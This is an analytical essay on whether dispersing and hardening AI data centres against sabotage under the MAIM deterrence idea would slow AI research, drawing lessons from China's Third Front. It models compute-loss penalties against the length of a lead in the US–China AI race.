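In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The threatened power would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded, by secretly interfering with training runs or, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the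 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps. China would expect to be almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence, so it would sabotage American projects, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want data centres built in rural areas, so that a rival could hit them without killing civilians, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. These sites would be as remote as a Third Front factory, but they are meant to stay easy to find and destroy instead of being protected from attack.

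Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for the research institute RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about its rival's progress to tell when to strike. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks against them are already routine, and that threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defence.

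Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make such attacks less rewarding. Measures for this include hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres and keeping spare capacity. They are the closest modern counterpart to the Third Front's rule that industry be dispersed, hidden and built near mountains.

Hiding data centres also makes diplomacy harder. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Agreements to slow down would also become harder to check. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a following one, each of which pays to monitor the other. With the paper's illustrative numbers, both have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19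 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, they have no reason to start. Many hidden sites would presumably be more expensive to audit than a few open ones.

The first large attacks on data centres came in a regional war and had little to do with superintelligence. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. A strike in April damaged the Bahrain operation again, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. In July, after Iran claimed missile strikes on two Amazon sites in Bahrain, satellite images showed damage to both, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

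Six months after the first attack, AWS gave up on restoring some of the data. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain operation was effectively offline. In the Emirates, AWS divides its data centres into three separate zones, and it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of them. Customers with copies in another zone could carry on, which is the benefit dispersal is supposed to bring. Physical protection costs more than copying data. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* notes that hardened sites cost extra, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground ones.

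No published study appears to compare these plans with the Third Front. The nearest thing is an online comment in Hacker News' *China's Data Center Boom*, where a reader suggested building data centres deep underground. Another replied that Mao had tried siting industry for survival, and that places an enemy cannot easily reach are hard to reach in peacetime too. The remark is about remoteness, and a conclusion about the speed of AI research needs much more. Four claims would all have to be true:

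1. The Third Front's losses came from dispersal, and not from remoteness, haste, secrecy or bad planning.
2. AI research depends on keeping its equipment close together, as factory production did.
3. When computing becomes less efficient, research slows by a comparable amount.
4. The slowdown comes within the months or years that a lead in AI lasts.

### Whether dispersal caused the losses

Dispersal raised costs at Shiyan, but nobody has calculated the total increase. The largest documented losses came from remoteness, as on the Chengdu–Kunming railway, or from haste, as at the Wuyang steelworks.

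The figures that look easiest to apply to AI do not measure the effect of dispersal. The 15 to 30 per cent productivity gap is between firms in the Third Front region and firms elsewhere, regardless of whether a factory was on one site or split into 23 parts. The 20 to 30 per cent utilisation of military plants dates from the 1980s, when the government was ordering fewer weapons.

China's western computing hubs help to separate these causes, because they are remote but were not dispersed for defence. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) groups them with the state projects that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. Some of the hubs have stood largely idle, so remoteness and political siting can leave machines unused even when dispersal is not the goal.

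An owner of AI compute who fears missiles might still end up with most of the Third Front's problems. Mazarr recommends hiding sites as well as dispersing them, and a hidden site is likely to be far from fibre, power and staff. A government that expects war will also be in a hurry. The whole Third Front loss is therefore a reasonable warning about a crash programme of secret mountain sites, but it is weak evidence about splitting computing among ordinary, well-connected sites.

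### Chips, people and cut cables

Epoch AI estimates that, with dedicated fibre, distance slows a training run by at most 5 per cent, and most other AI work needs less data traffic. Distance therefore matters far less for computing itself than it did for Shiyan's lorries.

Researchers also need to be near their equipment, or at least able to use it. China's nuclear theorists moved to Sichuan without their computer. An AI laboratory can instead keep its researchers in the city and put its chips elsewhere. That would make it less likely to lose its leading scientists the way the weapons institute did.

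This advantage depends on the sites staying connected. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks are the first resort under MAIM, and dispersing buildings doesn't stop hackers. A government might therefore disconnect its protected sites from outside networks. Researchers would then have to live near the sites, as the weapons scientists did, and if the sites were also disconnected from one another, no training run could use more than one. Isolating sites from hackers may therefore slow research in a way that protecting them from bombs need not.

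### From lost efficiency to lost speed

A laboratory that loses 30 per cent of its compute may slow by less than 30 per cent, because it can drop its least promising experiments. A simple model sets research speed equal to C^p, where C is the laboratory's effective compute as a share of what it would have on a single good site. If p is 1, speed falls in proportion to compute. If p is 0.5, speed varies with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles speed. Gan assumes that p is 0.5 and does not estimate it.

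At that power, an efficiency loss of 15 per cent reduces research speed to 0.85^0.5, or 0.92, of its original level, a slowdown of about 8 per cent. A loss of 30 per cent slows research by about 16 per cent. If utilisation fell from 80 to 25 per cent, effective compute would fall to 31 per cent of its original level, and research would slow by about 44 per cent. These slowdowns are research-speed penalties, the percentages by which research slows when compute is dispersed instead of concentrated.

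Economists have tried to measure how far compute limits AI research, with conflicting results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how readily a firm replaces one with the other when their relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means that researchers can largely stand in for missing compute, while one near 0 means that they cannot.

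The estimate is 2.58 if the input is raw computing power, and about 0 if it is the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. The results differ because raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment near that scale rose faster than wages. Laboratories kept buying compute, which looks like substitution of compute for labor under the first measure and dependence on compute under the second.

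If compute and labour start with equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula, a 30 per cent loss of compute slows research by about 16 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58, and by the full 30 per cent with an elasticity of 0. The fall in utilisation from 80 to 25 per cent slows research by 38 per cent with the higher elasticity and 69 per cent with the lower. The elasticity estimates rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

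Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of 0.7, a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With this value, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a laboratory had, because it would run short of compute for experiments. The formula also implies that the power p starts near 0.5, if compute and labour matter equally, and rises towards 1 as AI makes research labour plentiful and compute becomes the only scarce input. AI researchers also need chips to run, so a cut in compute reduces both the workforce and the experiments.

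*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is at this end of the range because it assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. If that is literally true, a laboratory with 30 per cent less compute makes 30 per cent less progress at any given stage. Forecasters' informal estimates run from about 0.4, based on surveys of AI researchers, to about 0.8 when AI does nearly all the research.

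Another reason to expect a high power is that many improvements only pay off at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such improvements, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that if compute had stayed fixed, the efficiency of algorithms would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, instead of every 7. Dispersal would lower the level of compute without stopping its growth, so this calculation does not give a value for p. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still left the experiment bottleneck out of its model and named it as a subject for future research.

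The table applies four powers to six possible losses. Five of the losses come from the Third Front, and the sixth, 5 per cent, is Epoch AI's upper limit for training over dedicated fibre.

| Loss of effective compute | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%: training over dedicated fibre | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 15%: low end of the regional productivity gap | 6% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
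| 21%: less spending turned into usable plant (56% against 71%) | 9% | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| 30%: high end of the productivity gap | 13% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| 62%: lower heavy-industry output per yuan invested | 32% | 39% | 54% | 62% |
| 69%: utilisation of 25% instead of 80% | 37% | 44% | 61% | 69% |

Moving from the 15 per cent loss to the largest loss multiplies the penalty by at least four at any given power, while moving from the lowest power to the highest multiplies it by at most about two and a half at any given loss. The penalty therefore depends mostly on the choice of Third Front figure.

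Utilisation is the worst Third Front figure to apply to AI research, because the arms plants lacked orders while AI developers are short of computing. A dispersed laboratory could still have idle chips if its sites were too small for its jobs. In the earlier example of 6,000-chip experiments, ten sites used 60 per cent of their chips and a single site used 96 per cent. If the laboratory had no other use for the leftover chips, and research speed scaled with the computing used to the power of 0.5, research would be about 21 per cent slower.

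The productivity gap is more moderate, but it describes firms in poor mountain provinces in 2004 and applies to AI computing only by analogy. The 5 per cent limit is a better guide for well-connected sites because Epoch AI derived it from the traffic that training requires, though the limit depends on the assumed batch size.

A low power also makes an attack less harmful. At a power of 0.5, a laboratory that loses half its chips still works at 71 per cent of its former speed. So if dispersal slows research only a little because compute matters little, it is also less valuable as protection against an attack.

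### Running losses and the length of a lead

A slowdown matters in a race if it uses up the leader's advantage. Suppose a laboratory with a six-month lead disperses, and its rival moves as fast as the laboratory would have without dispersing. With a 16 per cent penalty, the laboratory loses about one month of progress every six months, so its lead lasts about three years. The lead lasts more than six years with an 8 per cent penalty and about 14 months with a 44 per cent penalty.

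In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top human experts in every field. Over that period, a 16 per cent penalty causes a delay of nearly three months, or half of a six-month lead, while a 44 per cent penalty causes a delay of about eight months, which is longer than the lead itself.

Real leads may be shorter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. A 16 per cent penalty would use up a lead of that size in 12 to 18 months. If both countries dispersed their computing and suffered the same penalty, the leader would stay ahead, but both would progress more slowly.

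A rival that learns from the leader is also slower to catch up. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has fewer of these ideas left to learn as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures are assumptions about a scenario, not measurements, but they show why a lead in months is a poor guide to how long the leader can slow down without losing it.

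### A year's delay

Dispersal can also delay research by making it wait for buildings. A laboratory that must stop work for a year while it builds protected sites would lose a six-month lead after six months if its rival kept its own pace, and after about 12 months in Gan's calibration. Any continuing slowdown would do less harm over that year, because the laboratory would still make some progress. A laboratory working 16 per cent slower would take more than six years to lose as much progress as the year-long stoppage, and one working 44 per cent slower would take more than two.

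Owners are more likely to keep the existing campus running while new capacity arrives late than to stop work altogether. In a fast-growing industry, that delay is still a large loss. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a laboratory whose new chips are always a year late has a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have.

| New capacity arrives late by | Compute, compared with no delay | Penalty at p = 0.5 | A six-month lead lasts |
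|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 16% | about 38 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 29% | about 20 months |
| 10 months | 31% | 44% | about 14 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 12 months |

A three-month delay is thus about as damaging as the high end of the Third Front's productivity gap, and a ten-month delay about as damaging as the drop in utilisation from 80 to 25 per cent. These equivalences hold whatever the power, because both losses reduce the amount of compute. If compute doubled only once a year, a delay would have to last about six months to match the productivity gap and 20 months to match the drop in utilisation.

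Delay was also one of the Third Front's worst problems, most clearly at the Jiuquan steelworks. Large data centres take years to build even without the complications of protection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus at Abilene in Texas, and four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion site. Epoch AI expects most big projects to take closer to two years, because builders can work on several buildings at once.

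Dispersal may shorten these times at sites with spare electricity, which would make the delay in the table negative. It may lengthen them at sites underground or in remote valleys. The choice of site could therefore matter more for research speed than the number of sites.

### Moving old chips or placing new ones

The Third Front combined relocation with new construction, and an owner of data centres has the same two options. Retrofitting means moving chips that are already working, which sit idle while they are in transit or waiting for power. If a laboratory moved all its chips at once and needed three months, it would lose three months of research. If it moved a tenth at a time, with each batch out of use for three months, the move would take 30 months. Research would run only about 5 per cent slower during that time if its speed scaled with compute to the power of 0.5, for a total loss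 of about a month and a half. At a power of 1, both methods would lose three months of research.

When compute is growing quickly, there is little reason to move old chips. If the total doubles every six months and every new chip goes to a dispersed site, dispersed sites will hold three-quarters of the chips a year after the first ones open, and about 94 per cent after two years. The owner avoids the cost of moving chips and can design the software and networks for many sites from the start. China in the 1960s could not rely on growth like this, so the coastal factories still held much of its industry when Third Front construction ended.

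An owner who disperses from the start has to choose the sites two or more years before the chips arrive. A laboratory that waits until it holds a six-month lead and fears an attack will get its first protected sites too late to help in that race. Its quickest protection is to keep copies of its models and code at sites that already exist, much as Zhou Guangzhao sent his institute's research records to the state archives before the move to Sichuan.

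The Third Front's local gains took two decades to appear, so similar gains from data centres would come long after an 18-month race was over. They would probably also be smaller, because a data centre employs far fewer people than a lorry factory and so trains fewer who might start their own firms.
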